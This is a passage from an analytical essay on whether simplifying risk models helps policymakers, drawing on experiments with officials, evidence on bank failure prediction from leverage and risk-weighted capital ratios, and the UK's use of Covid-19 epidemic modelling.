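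A large effect even made the evaluation seem more reliable. The sample is not representative, since only 0.7% of the people the researchers emailed took part and 2.5% of participants held elected office. But the pattern is a reason for care when simplifying a risk model. The range of possible outcomes is often the most important part of the model's results, and it is an obvious thing to cut from a summary. Cutting it would leave officials who already pay more attention to an estimate's size than to its reliability with even less information about how uncertain the estimate is.

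### Whether simpler presentation helps

The Paris result counts against the third premise, at least for presentation, because the most detailed chart changed policymakers' views the most. They rated the three charts as equally credible, and the detailed one as slightly more informative than the plain box. The detailed chart may have had more effect because its 30 dots show where most of the models agree and how few are at the extremes, while a box shows only that estimates vary. If so, the extra detail made the forecast easier to understand.

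Vivalt and Coville found something similar in a warm-up question about temperature. Participants gave about 0.1 less weight to an estimate on its own, or with only a confidence interval, than to one that also came with the middle half of the distribution and its extremes. In pilots, Spohn and colleagues found that officials' choices did not differ systematically between tables with fewer than 10 features and tables with more than 20, which suggests the longer tables did not overwhelm them.

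Some evidence also favours simplifying. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US federal employees for the highest cost at which they would support various invented programmes. The sample was 192 people from 22 agencies, according to a summary in the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. The descriptions varied in how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it improved the final outcome or only an intermediate one. Toma and Bell combined these into a single measure of impact, in person-years.

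Officials' valuations of programmes rose much more slowly than the programmes' impact. The elasticity was 0.33, so doubling a programme's impact raised the amount they would pay by only about 26%. Toma and Bell tried two ways of making the comparison easier. Showing two similar programmes side by side raised the elasticity by 0.26, so that doubling the impact raised the valuation by about 51%. A calculator that converted the total cost into an annual cost per person reached raised the elasticity by 0.20, so that doubling the impact raised the valuation by about 44%.

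An elasticity below 1 may reflect preferences rather than a mistake, because an official may value launching a programme whatever its size. But if preferences were the only cause, a calculator that added no new information should have made no difference. When asked what prevented them from using evidence, federal employees most often cited uncertainty about how to turn it into action and difficulty interpreting recommendations.

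These results are compatible with those from Paris. The calculator did some arithmetic for the officials and left the original figures in view, while the dots gave negotiators a better basis for judging the forecast. Both helped readers with a step they found difficult, without removing any information. None of these experiments supports cutting detail to make results easier to understand.

A presentation can also be more persuasive without being more informative. Spohn and colleagues found that officials were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when its description gave the effect as a percentage change rather than in percentage points or standard deviations. A rise in employment from 10% to 15% is an increase of 5 percentage points or of 50%, but 50% sounds much better. A modeller who judged presentations only by how much they influenced officials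 would choose the percentage.

### From belief to adoption

Even a large change in belief may not change a decision. Suppose the official in the flood example will order barriers if they believe the chance of flooding is above 20%. If they start at 10% and the model forecasts 30%, they must give the forecast a weight above 0.5 to act. At a weight of 0.3, their belief rises to 16% and they order no barriers, just as if they had ignored the model. If they had started at 19%, a weight of 0.1 would have been enough. The average weight officials give a model is therefore little guide to whether it affects their decisions, unless we also know how close they were to deciding differently.

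The second experiment by Hjort and colleagues directly measured whether policymakers used research. The team randomly invited 881 of 1,818 Brazilian mayors attending a national convention in 2016 to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. The presenter explained, without jargon, several studies in which reminder letters had led more people to pay their taxes, and handed out a printed summary. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later to ask whether they sent reminders.

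Mayors chose whether to attend, so the researchers compared all invited mayors with all uninvited ones and scaled up the difference to account for invitees who did not attend. They estimate that attending raised the chance of using reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from 31.7% in the uninvited group. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the data are compatible with effects from almost zero to about 21 points.

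Attending also made beliefs about the letters more accurate. In municipalities whose mayors had not been invited, estimates of the letters' effect were off by an average of 7 percentage points from the 12% that the presenter reported, and attending reduced this error by a fifth. Tax officials in the attending mayors' municipalities also became more accurate, although the session was for mayors. So the session still had some effect on beliefs more than a year later, whereas in the memory experiments a statistic lost most of its effect on members of the public within a day. However, the mayors had a printed summary to pass on to their staff.

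This is the best evidence here that officials act on research, and the research was simplified. But the experiment didn't compare the talk with a more detailed version, so it cannot show that simplifying made the difference. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a recommendation without evidence might have worked equally well, or that some mayors may only have needed to hear that such letters exist. In either case, a short narrative about what to do would have been enough.

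Vivalt and Coville came close to measuring decisions by asking 308 participants to divide a small sum between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promising to carry out one person's choice. Participants gave 7.1 percentage points more of the money to cash transfers when the estimate they saw for that program was 1 percentage point higher. Those who saw wide confidence intervals gave cash transfers 8.4 points less. People who underestimate uncertainty when forming beliefs may therefore still avoid it when spending money, at least if someone has shown it to them.

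### From research findings to risk models

All of these studies except the Paris experiment tested how officials respond to evaluations of social programmes. A mayor who doubts that reminder letters work can send some and count the payments, but nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to use it. An evaluation also concerns a specific action, whereas a risk model may describe a harm without showing which policy would reduce it. Finally, an evaluation's result is a measured average, while a risk model's depends on assumptions that an official may have political reasons to dispute. For these reasons, officials could well give a risk model less weight than the 0.37 that Brazilian officials gave to a first study, and be less likely to act on it.

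The Paris experiment still contradicts the strongest version of the second premise, that officials disregard any model they cannot follow. No participant could have learned from a chart how 30 climate models work, yet about four in five adopted the forecast or moved towards it. They may have relied on the reputation of the IPCC, since the researchers named its latest assessment as the source of the models. The builders of a less familiar model would lack that advantage and might have to earn trust through a record of accurate results, as Little suggested for models in business.

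A weaker claim may still be true, that officials would give a model more weight if they understood it better. To test this, researchers would have to show officials the same forecast from two models, only one of which the officials could follow. None of these experiments did that, and none replaced a detailed model with a simpler one, so their evidence on the third premise is only about how results are presented. A modeller who wants more influence can try a better chart or a calculator first, since neither requires removing anything from the model.

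## Fidelity: when a simple measure predicts better than a detailed model

A simpler model sometimes predicts better than a detailed one. In those cases, simplifying doesn't require the trade-off in the fourth premise of the case for simplifying, which accepts less accuracy in return for more use. The best-known evidence comes from banking. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a ratio that anyone can work out from a bank's accounts separated the large banks that later failed from those that survived, while the risk-adjusted ratio at the centre of international regulation did not. This result is narrower than its reputation suggests, because it holds for large banks, comes mostly from one crisis, and compares the simple ratio with a measure that wasn't very detailed.

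### Why extra detail can make predictions worse

Any sample of data, such as 30 years of loan losses, contains chance variation as well as lasting patterns, and a model with many adjustable parameters can fit both. Fitting the chance variation is called overfitting. It makes a model match the past closely but predict badly, because that particular variation will not recur.

A model's expected error has three parts:

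expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the truth and a model's average prediction when it is refitted to many different samples. Variance is how much its predictions differ from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the outcome that no model can predict. Simplifying a model usually increases its bias, because the simpler model leaves out something real, and reduces its variance, because it has fewer parameters that chance patterns in a sample can distort.

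Suppose two models forecast the number of bank failures next year. The simple model's forecasts are 3 too low on average and vary between samples with a standard deviation of 2. Its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 4, so its expected squared error is 13, excluding noise. The complex model's forecasts are only 1 too low on average, but their standard deviation is 5, so its error is 1 + 25 = 26, twice as large. With ten times as much data, both variances fall to about a tenth, and the errors become 9.4 for the simple model and 3.5 for the complex one. The complex model becomes more accurate once the sample is about 2.6 times its original size.

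*Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2014) reproduces an example by Gigerenzer and Brighton based on London's daily temperatures in 2000. The true pattern over the year was a polynomial of degree 3, a curve with at most two turning points. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted polynomials of different degrees to samples of 30 noisy observations. Higher degrees fitted the samples better, but degree 3 predicted the whole year best. Degree 2, though too simple to match the true pattern, predicted better than degree 10.

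A simpler model can predict better even than one whose structure is exactly right. In *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) generated artificial share prices from a formula in which each day's volatility depends on the previous three days. They estimated models that based volatility on between one and five previous days. With less than about two years of data, the one-day model predicted volatility better than the three-day model. The three-day model had the same structure as the formula, but its estimated parameters differed from the formula's. It predicted better than the one-day model only with more than 100,000 days of data, about 400 years of trading.

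Investors face a similar problem when choosing a portfolio. The standard method uses each asset's expected return, its volatility and how it moves with every other asset. For 25 assets, that means 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances, or 350 estimates. Putting an equal share of the money into each asset requires no estimates. A 2007 study by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, which Haldane and Madouros cite, found that the standard method needs more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data to do better than equal shares.

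### Two ways to measure a bank's capital

A bank's leverage ratio is its capital divided by its total assets. It is a proxy measure, an easily observed quantity that stands in for a risk, in this case the risk that losses will use up the bank's capital. The risk-weighted ratio divides the same capital by the total after multiplying each asset by a weight, set by regulators, for its riskiness. Under Basel I, the 1988 international agreement on bank capital, a business loan had a weight of 100% and a mortgage 50%.

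Suppose two banks each have £4 billion of capital and £100 billion of assets, but one holds only business loans and the other only mortgages. Both have a leverage ratio of 4%. Their risk-weighted ratios are 4% and 8%, because mortgages carry half the risk weight of business loans. If mortgages really are half as risky, the risk-weighted ratio captures a difference that the leverage ratio misses. But it would still make the mortgage bank look twice as safe if house prices were about to collapse and that bank were the more dangerous one.

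Later agreements made the weights far more detailed. Basel II, in 2004, let banks use their own models to calculate weights for their loans. The rulebook grew from 30 pages for Basel I to 347 for Basel II and 616 for Basel III in 2010. Haldane and Madouros of the Bank of England estimated that a large bank's calculations could easily involve several million parameters. Banks typically estimated these from 20 to 30 years of data on loans and less than five years of data on markets.

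### Which ratio predicted failure

Haldane and Madouros compared about 100 banks from around the world that had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis that followed, 37 failed or needed government intervention. These banks had entered the crisis with significantly lower leverage ratios than the survivors, by 1.2 percentage points on average, but their risk-weighted ratios were not significantly different. In a regression that included both ratios, a leverage ratio one percentage point higher was associated with about 30% lower odds of failure, and the risk-weighted ratio had no significant effect. For 45 of the banks, they could also test the ratio of stock-market value to total assets, which explained about ten times as much of the variation in failure as the risk-weighted ratio did.

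This comparison does not test the detailed bank models, with their millions of parameters, that Basel II introduced. *Taking uncertainty seriously* (2021), the journal version of the paper by Aikman and colleagues, points out that banks' reported ratios for 2006 still followed Basel I, which had only a few categories of risk. Most of the risk weights were fixed by agreement, so overfitting cannot explain why the risk-weighted ratio did badly. Either the weights ranked the assets' risks wrongly, or banks had bought assets whose weights were too low for their risk. The comparison therefore shows that a ratio with poor risk weights can predict worse than one with no weights.

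Haldane and Madouros found the reverse among small banks when they repeated the analysis for about 8,500 US banks with insured deposits, 442 of which failed from 2007 onwards. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, and the leverage ratio alone did not. When the regression included both, banks with higher leverage ratios were more likely to fail. This is probably because, among banks with the same risk-weighted ratio, those with higher leverage ratios hold riskier assets, since dividing a bank's leverage ratio by its risk-weighted ratio gives the average risk weight of its assets. For small banks, the weights seem to have identified the riskier assets correctly and, if anything, to have understated the differences between them.

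The paper offers two explanations for the reversal. US banks already faced a limit on leverage, which may have encouraged them to hold riskier assets. Alternatively, the risks of a small local bank may be easier to calibrate.

To test the second explanation, they compared models of different sizes on the same US banks. The largest used five indicators that supervisors commonly rely on: capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. Others used one indicator each, and the simplest gave every bank the same probability of failure. They estimated each model on a random sample of banks, used it to predict failures among about 4,300 others, and repeated this 10,000 times for each sample size. With samples of 100 banks, the five-indicator model did worse than every one-indicator model and the constant-probability model. With samples of 1,000, it did better than the constant-probability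 model but still worse than the model that used only liquidity, measured as the share of a bank's assets in cash, government bonds and deposits with other banks.

This is a test of overfitting, unlike the comparison of large banks. About 5% of the banks failed, so a typical sample of 100 contained only five failures from which to estimate the effects of five indicators. When a harm is rare, the number of recorded disasters limits how detailed a reliable model can be, however many uneventful cases there are. This is a problem for AI risk models with many parameters. The result for samples of 1,000 is less impressive because the researchers already knew that liquidity was the indicator to choose, whereas a regulator in 2006 could have picked a worse one.

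Yang (2016), in *Predicting bank failures*, found a similar split by size within the United States. The study covers 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and uses data from a year before each failure, with controls for loan quality, profits, funding and the local economy. Yang tested whether adding each ratio improved a model that already included the other. For the largest tenth of banks, adding the leverage ratio made a significant difference, but adding the risk-weighted ratio made almost no difference. For the rest, the risk-weighted ratio was more informative. Over the whole sample, however, the choice of ratio hardly mattered, because the other variables contributed so much to the predictions. With either ratio, the model gave a failing bank a higher probability of failure than a surviving one about 96% of the time.

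Yang suggests that larger banks' risks are harder to assess because their portfolios are more varied and complex. This fits the data better than Yang's other explanation, that large banks may have used their own models to understate their risks. Such models are unlikely to explain much of the result, because US rules generally reserve them for banks with more than $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposures, and hardly any of the 100 largest banks were among the failures in Yang's data, since the government rescued them instead.

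### Short decision trees

A single ratio ignores most of the ways a bank can fail. Doctors have a tool that uses a little more information, the fast-and-frugal tree. It consists of a few yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, and at least one answer to each question leads directly to a decision. One such tree assigns patients with a suspected heart attack to intensive or normal care after at most three questions.

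Aikman and colleagues built a decision tree for banks. Their work extended the research behind Haldane and Madouros's comparison of large banks, so the two are not independent. Of the 116 banks in their sample, drawn from 25 countries, 42 failed. For each of 11 measures, they found the threshold that did best at flagging failures without flagging survivors. With the leverage ratio, the share of failures flagged exceeded the share of survivors flagged by about 40 percentage points. The difference was 22 points for the Basel I ratio and 14 for the net stable funding ratio, a complex measure that weights assets and liabilities by how easily a bank could sell or lose them.

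They then arranged four of the better measures by economic judgement:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the leverage ratio below 4.1%? | Red flag | Next question |
| Is stock-market value below 16.8% of risk-weighted assets? | Red flag | Next question |
| Is wholesale funding, mostly borrowed from other institutions and markets, below $177 billion? | Green flag | Next question |
| Are loans more than 1.4 times deposits? | Red flag | Green flag |

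The tree gives the Swiss bank UBS, which needed a rescue, a red flag at the first question because its leverage ratio was 1.7%. UBS would have passed the second and fourth questions, and a regression would have let those strengths offset its low leverage ratio. The tree misses Wachovia, an American bank with a leverage ratio of 5.6% and loans equal to 1.21 times its deposits. Wachovia's collapse was partly due to large holdings of subprime mortgages, which none of the four questions covers.

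The tree flagged 82% of the banks that failed, but also 50% of those that survived. The leverage ratio alone flagged 74% and 35%, respectively. In a sample of this size, the tree catches about three more failures but raises about 11 more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if missing a failure is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. It probably is, given the cost of a large bank's collapse. These rates overstate how well both methods predict failures, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same banks.

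In a stricter test, Aikman and colleagues built trees and regressions on a random 70% of the banks and tested them on the rest, 1,000 times. The two methods performed about equally well. The regression did better than trees built by an algorithm when both used all four measures, and worse when both used three. Trees arranged by judgement did slightly better than those built by the algorithm. So the tree was much easier to follow than the regression with little or no loss of accuracy, as the fourth premise requires. But the regression used the same few measures, so it was hardly a detailed model.

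A later test also supports using several simple measures together. *The more the merrier* (Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues, 2021) applied threshold rules to the capital and liquidity ratios of global banks in 2005 and 2006, separately and in combination. In a summary, Buckmann and colleagues conclude that the results generally favour a small set of different measures.

### What happens when a measure becomes a rule

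A measure that predicted well before regulators used it may do worse afterwards. A leverage limit lets a bank with £4 billion of capital hold the same amount of assets whether they are government bonds or speculative loans. If the limit constrains the bank, it can raise its profits by swapping the bonds for the loans, which increases its risk without changing the ratio. This is a form of gaming, which means changing behaviour to improve a measured result without reducing the risk it is meant to measure.

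In *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang (2017) use a theoretical model to show that banks bound by a leverage limit have an incentive to take more risk. But the limit also makes them hold more capital, which in the model should more than offset the extra risk and make banks more stable. Data on a large sample of EU banks supported both predictions. A leverage limit can therefore still make banks more stable, even if the ratio becomes less useful as a warning sign.

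Banks can game complex rules too. Yang cites Mariathasan and Merrouche, who found that banks reported less risk after they began to calculate risk weights with their own models, and that the drop was larger among banks with little capital. Aikman and colleagues argue that complicated rules make gaming harder for regulators to detect, and that combining several simple measures leaves less room for it. For example, a bank that swaps bonds for speculative loans keeps the same leverage ratio but worsens its risk-weighted capital ratio.

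The evidence is mixed on whether leverage stops predicting bank failure once regulators limit it. In the sample of 116 banks, leverage predicted failure less well among US banks, which already faced a limit, than among the others. But Yang found that the leverage ratio predicted the failure of larger US banks, even though US regulators have had a leverage rule since the 1980s.

Another weakness is that most of these studies examine one crisis. Yang reviews research on other periods, which is less favourable to the leverage ratio. Estrella and colleagues studied US bank failures around 1990 and found that the leverage and risk-weighted ratios predicted failure equally well up to two years ahead, but the risk-weighted ratio did better over longer periods. Mayes and Stremmel found a slight advantage for the leverage ratio in US data from 1992 to 2012.

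Neither ratio was much help in predicting the US bank failures of 2023. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic all had leverage ratios of about 8% or more, nearly twice the threshold in the tree. Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term government-backed bonds. These bonds have very low risk weights because the borrower is unlikely to default, but their prices fall when interest rates rise. At the end of 2022, the bank had about $16 billion of equity and about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds. It did not have to deduct those losses from its equity because it planned to hold the bonds until they matured. More than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

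More detailed credit-risk weights would not have helped, because they measure the risk of default and the danger came from rising interest rates. A stress test with a sharp rise in rates could have exposed the losses, but so could a single subtraction, because the bank had published the market value of its bonds. Deducting the losses from its capital would have reduced its leverage ratio to less than 1%. The leverage ratio failed here because its capital figure left out these losses, and correcting it would have required only one more number.

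Regulators now use both ratios but disagree about which should come first. Basel III set a minimum leverage ratio of 3% as a backstop to the risk-weighted requirements. Haldane and Madouros wanted leverage to have at least equal status for the largest banks. They calculated that a threshold of about 4% would have best balanced missed failures against false alarms, and that guarding against failure in the crisis would have required more than 7%. The United States required 5% from its largest banking groups and 6% from their insured banks. In November 2025, US regulators reduced both figures from April 2026 to 3% plus half of the group's surcharge for systemic importance, with the addition capped at one percentage point for the insured banks. The regulators argued that leverage should be a backstop, because a binding limit discourages banks from low-risk business such as trading government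 bonds.

### When detail pays

To find out when a detailed approach works, Aikman and colleagues simulated a typical large British bank's business loans. They drew ten-year blocks from the record of corporate bond defaults between 1920 and 2011 and joined them into 100 artificial histories, each 100,000 years long. They set the bank's capital by three rules. Basel I requires £8 for every £100 lent to a business. The standardised version of Basel II requires between £1.60 and £12, depending on the borrower's credit rating. The model-based version puts the probability of default for each rating into a formula designed so that losses exceed capital only once in 1,000 years. Aikman and colleagues estimated that probability from the previous five years.

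Losses exceeded capital about once in 100 years under the model-based rule, ten times as often as intended, and never under the two simpler rules. The simpler rules required more capital, but the standardised rule still did better after the researchers scaled its requirement down to the model-based rule's average. The model-based rule failed because it relied on a short history of defaults. After five calm years, it estimated a low probability of default and required little capital, which left the bank exposed when defaults returned.

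With about 20 years of data instead of five, the model-based rule came close to its target. But a long history helps only if the system is stable, because a model that averages over decades adjusts slowly when the economy changes. The rule was also less reliable when the data had fat tails, meaning that extreme years were more common than a normal distribution implies. The researchers confirmed this with artificial data, making the tails fatter while keeping the mean and variance constant.

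For the riskiest loans, the model-based rule did better. Losses exceeded capital in 6% of years under that rule, compared with 19% under the standardised rule and 30% under Basel I. The model-based rule required two to three times as much capital for these loans, while a flat £8 per £100 treats them like ordinary loans. In terms of the earlier formula, the flat rule's bias on these loans outweighed the benefit of having no variance.

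Detail is also more useful when modellers know how a system works, because they can measure some parameters separately instead of estimating everything from the rare event they want to predict. An epidemic modeller can learn how long people stay infectious by studying patients, without waiting for several epidemics. A banker has no comparable way to learn how often house prices fall everywhere at once.

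When these conditions hold only in part, combining a detailed model with a simple limit may work better than using either alone. Aikman and colleagues added a floor to the model-based rule, which kept the estimated probability of default for each rating from dropping below half its historical average. For all but the riskiest loans, losses then never exceeded capital, and the bank generally needed less capital than under the standardised rule. The EU has been phasing in a different kind of floor since January 2025. By 2030, a bank that uses its own models will have to count risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5% of the amount the standardised rules would give.

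## Legibility: what ministers understood of epidemic models

Legibility depends on three separate abilities: reading a model's result, following its reasoning and knowing what it leaves out. Hallett (2025), the retired judge who chairs the UK's public Covid-19 Inquiry, reports in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that ministers had trouble with all three during the pandemic. The most damaging misunderstandings were about the conditions attached to a result, and a simpler model would have had conditions too. The United States relied for a time on a model whose results anyone could read, but the model's forecasts were poor.

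### Reading the result

Helen MacNamara, then deputy cabinet secretary, said that many ministers doubted their ability to understand technical material. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the Inquiry that it was "hard work" to make sure Boris Johnson had understood a graph. In private notes from 2020, Vallance wrote that Johnson found relative and absolute risk almost impossible to understand and struggled with doubling times.

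The doubling time is the number of days in which infections double, and it determines how much they grow during a delay. If infections double every four days, a week's delay multiplies them by about 3.4. If they double every five and a half days, it multiplies them by about 2.4. Ministers need to be able to use this number to judge whether a decision can wait until next week. In March 2020 scientists estimated that infections were doubling every five to six days, but in June Neil Ferguson, who led the modelling team at Imperial College London, told MPs that they had doubled every three to four days before lockdown (Medical Xpress, 2020).

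Simplifying the models would not have solved this problem, because even the simplest epidemic model has a doubling time. Explaining the science better may not have been enough either. Johnson thought Vallance and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, presented it very well. But Vallance noted in May 2020 that Johnson could keep the different types of test in his head "for a session and then it goes", much as participants in the memory experiments forgot statistics within a day. These are one adviser's notes, written at the end of stressful days. Vallance did not think Johnson was unusual among politicians. Hallett recommends that governments prepare a short course on scientific and modelling concepts for ministers and officials to take at the start of an emergency.

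The modellers had little chance to find out how ministers interpreted their results. Ferguson (2023) states in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* that he had no meetings or discussions with ministers at any point in the pandemic. Vallance and Whitty carried the results to ministers and did not report the government's discussions back to SAGE, the scientific advisory group. They withheld this information to protect the advice from political influence, but this meant modellers could not correct a misreading. James Rubin, who chaired the subgroup on behaviour, said that its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole".

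### Following the reasoning: Report 9

The best-known British model result of the pandemic came from Report 9, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, which Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues published on 16 March 2020. Their model simulated individuals in Great Britain and the United States who lived in households, went to school or work, and infected one another. In the main scenario, each case at first infected an average of 2.4 others, and 0.9% of infected people died. If nobody took any measures or changed their behaviour, about 81% of the population would catch the virus. About 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, not counting extra deaths from overcrowded hospitals.

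The report then compared two strategies. Mitigation slows the epidemic without stopping its growth. The best version involved isolating cases, quarantining their households and keeping people over 70 away from others. It would have halved deaths to about 250,000 in Great Britain, but patients would still have needed at least eight times as many intensive-care beds as hospitals could provide in an emergency. Suppression reduces R, the average number of people each case infects, to below 1. It required case isolation, reduced contact across the whole population, and either household quarantine or the closure of schools and universities. Because infections would rise again once the measures ended, the government might have had to keep reimposing them until a vaccine arrived, perhaps 18 months later.

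A minister could have checked the headline figure by hand. Great Britain had about 65 million people. If 81% of them were infected and 0.9% of those infected died, there would be about 470,000 deaths, close to the model's 510,000. The model was detailed so that it could compare measures. Ferguson explains that a model of whole groups has to represent most measures in the same way, as a drop in contacts, whereas a model of individuals can distinguish isolating a case at home from working at home.

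But the assumed effects of the measures were largely guesswork. In a paper for SAGE on 25 February, which used the same model, Ferguson's team said that there were no reliable estimates of what such policies did, even for influenza, except for school closure, and that they had chosen "plausible values". For a paper on 3 March, Ferguson estimated the effect of closing pubs, restaurants and other gathering places from a quick search for surveys of how people spend their time. People spent 5.3% of their hours outside home, school and work in these places. Ferguson assumed that crowding tripled the risk there, so closing them would cut transmission outside home, school and work by 16%. An official who followed this reasoning would have trusted the estimate of total deaths more than the ranking of measures.

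The government already had much of the information in Report 9, which is often credited with causing the lockdown. On 3 March SAGE considered a summary which noted that, in the reasonable worst case, demand for hospital beds would greatly exceed supply even with the modelled measures. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling committee SPI-M-O, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that by the end of February it was clear that the epidemic would overwhelm the National Health Service (NHS) (openDemocracy, *Government’s pandemic modellers ‘weren’t given key policy information’*). The Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* records that by 13 March it was also clear that there were several times more cases than scientists had estimated. On 16 March, the day Report 9 came out, Johnson was already asking people to avoid unnecessary contact.

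Report 9 attributes its conclusion partly to hospital data. Figures from Italy and the UK had roughly doubled the expected demand for intensive care, and the NHS had become more certain of how many beds it could add. The model combined these figures with the projected epidemic under each strategy and produced a result anyone could understand, which was that demand under mitigation would be eight times capacity. This probably made the change of strategy easier to agree on and to defend. It is impossible to say whether ministers would have acted as quickly without the model, because the hospital data and the news from Italy also supported the change.

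### Modelling without knowing what was acceptable

SPI-M-O could have examined lockdown earlier. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, told the Inquiry that the committee was slow to study it in detail because it was not clear that such radical measures were politically acceptable. Ministers had not told the modellers what they were trying to achieve or what they had ruled out, so the modellers had to guess. Medley explained that "we cannot make a policy-neutral model", because anyone modelling the coming months has to assume something about what the government will do.

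Their guesses then limited the options that ministers saw. The Imperial paper of 25 February included measures strong enough to bring R below 1, but warned that measures which worked too well would only delay transmission until after they ended. Whitty worried that this would push the epidemic into the autumn or winter, when hospitals are busiest. For the next two weeks, SAGE asked for models of ways to flatten the peak while avoiding a second wave.

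The choice of goal also determined the advice on timing. A government that wants to flatten a peak can start its measures fairly late, preferably a month or so before the peak, but one that wants suppression should always start as early as possible. Shortly before 16 March, ministers were asked in a decision paper, later published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), to announce two measures but introduce them one to three weeks later, "when the overall effect would probably be better". Ferguson says that SAGE assumed mitigation in all its discussions of timing before 13 March. A minister who didn't know this could easily have taken the case for waiting as a general finding about epidemics.

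At least one modeller examined a more ambitious policy. On 1 March Steven Riley, also at Imperial, sent Ferguson a paper with three scenarios, which Ferguson describes in a statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The paper projected 464,000 UK deaths with no intervention, 339,000 if milder measures and caution cut R by a quarter, and 148 if immediate containment succeeded. The last figure assumed success, so it wasn't evidence that containment would work, but it showed how much the range of outcomes depended on which policies a modeller was willing to consider.

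Communication improved later. From December 2020 the head of the government's Covid-19 Taskforce attended SAGE and SPI-M-O meetings, and two modellers joined the taskforce part-time. Matt Keeling, a modeller at the University of Warwick, dated the first good dialogue between policymakers and scientists to early 2021. By then the modellers understood that ministers mainly wanted to avoid another large surge over the next six months. They could therefore advise lifting restrictions slowly and in order, so that data would show the effect of each step before the next. The models had become more complicated, with care homes and vaccination added, but modellers now knew which questions to answer. The vaccine and a slower timetable must also have made the conversation easier.

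### Why ministers took scenarios for forecasts

Hallett concludes that ministers did not understand the difference between forecasts, which answer "what will" questions, and scenarios, which answer "what if" questions. Whitty said that people often interpreted scenarios as predictions, although they "were not meant to be predictions, they were not presented as predictions".

The clearest example is from autumn 2020, when modellers drafted several reasonable worst-case scenarios, which describe the worst that could realistically happen if the government took no countermeasures. The government used these drafts in its public case for a second lockdown in England, which Johnson announced on 31 October. One curve on a chart at the press conference rose to about 4,000 deaths a day in December. Two days later, the *Daily Mail* called this an "apocalyptic forecast" in a headline, which said that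 it could be five times too high and that events had already disproved it.

From mid-November to mid-December, the UK recorded roughly 400 to 500 deaths a day. That comparison cannot show that the scenario was wrong, because the scenario assumed no lockdown. Suppose a model projects 3,000 hospital admissions a day without restrictions and 1,000 with them. If the government imposes restrictions and admissions peak at 1,000, the model was right, but a newspaper that compares the outcome with the larger number will report a threefold error. The *Daily Mail* also complained, more fairly, that the scenario was out of date, because the curve was already well above the recorded deaths when the government showed it, before the new restrictions began. A few days later, the UK Statistics Authority criticised the government for using such figures without publishing the data and assumptions behind them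 in time.

A minister might mistake a scenario for a forecast for several reasons. On a chart, the two look alike, with dates along the bottom and a curve rising towards the right. Ministers also want to know what will happen. Andrew Morris, who chaired the Scottish government's advisory group, said that normal advice to government often contains a single best prediction. A worst case is also a convenient argument for a policy already under discussion, particularly if the speaker leaves out "if we do nothing". Politicians and newspapers later criticised the modellers when scenarios mistaken for predictions did not come true, and Ferguson recalls that critics portrayed modellers as "relentlessly over-pessimistic doom-mongers".

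Modellers tried to prevent these misunderstandings. Angela McLean, who became SPI-M-O's executive co-chair in March 2020, briefed journalists and answered the taskforce's questions, and the committee wrote several explanatory papers. Hallett finds that understanding nonetheless remained deficient throughout the pandemic. A condition in a covering paper is easy to lose, as the history of "12 years" suggests. A chart showing the result with and without the policy side by side would at least keep the condition next to the number.

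### What the consensus minutes left out

SAGE gave its official written advice in minutes that stated a consensus. This followed Deirdre Hine's review of the response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, which recommended that governments receive "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". The minutes were short and readable, but they omitted minority opinions and only occasionally stated how confident the scientists were. Whitty said that stating confidence should have been routine from the beginning.

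Ferguson gives two examples of minutes that left out his disagreement. According to the minutes of 3 March, the share of infected people who died was likely to be lower than the 1% in the reasonable worst case. Ferguson had disagreed at several meetings, and later studies put the figure for the first wave at about 1%. According to the minutes of 5 March, there were "no scientific grounds to move away from containment efforts". Ferguson disagreed with that too, and recalls an animated discussion of the point. A minister who read only the minutes would have thought the scientists agreed on both points.

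Consensus wording could also hide urgency. On 13 March, ten days before the UK went into lockdown, *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020) recorded that the country remained on "broadly the same epidemic trajectory and time to peak" and that the modellers would discuss further distancing on 16 March.

Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, argued that stating a single view gives policymakers too few options. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, defended the practice because he thought ministers given a range of opinions would ask which scientist to listen to, and one person's view would then determine policy. Officials could observe SAGE's meetings, and Vallance and Whitty also described the range of opinion in oral briefings, though these helped only the people who heard them or read an accurate account.

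Accounts differ somewhat on how long a delay the process caused. Medley estimated two days at most. In a further statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson notes that Imperial published its first estimate of the fatality rate on 11 February, while SPI-M-O did not include one in a consensus statement until after 1 March. They are probably describing different delays, since agreeing on a text may take two days, but waiting for other groups to produce comparable estimates can take weeks. When an epidemic doubles every four days, even a two-day delay increases infections by 41%.

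Hallett judges that the consensus process was effective on balance, but recommends that future minutes state levels of confidence, explain the main uncertainties and set out a menu of options. These additions would lengthen the minutes slightly but tell ministers more about what the advice did not settle.

### "Following the science"

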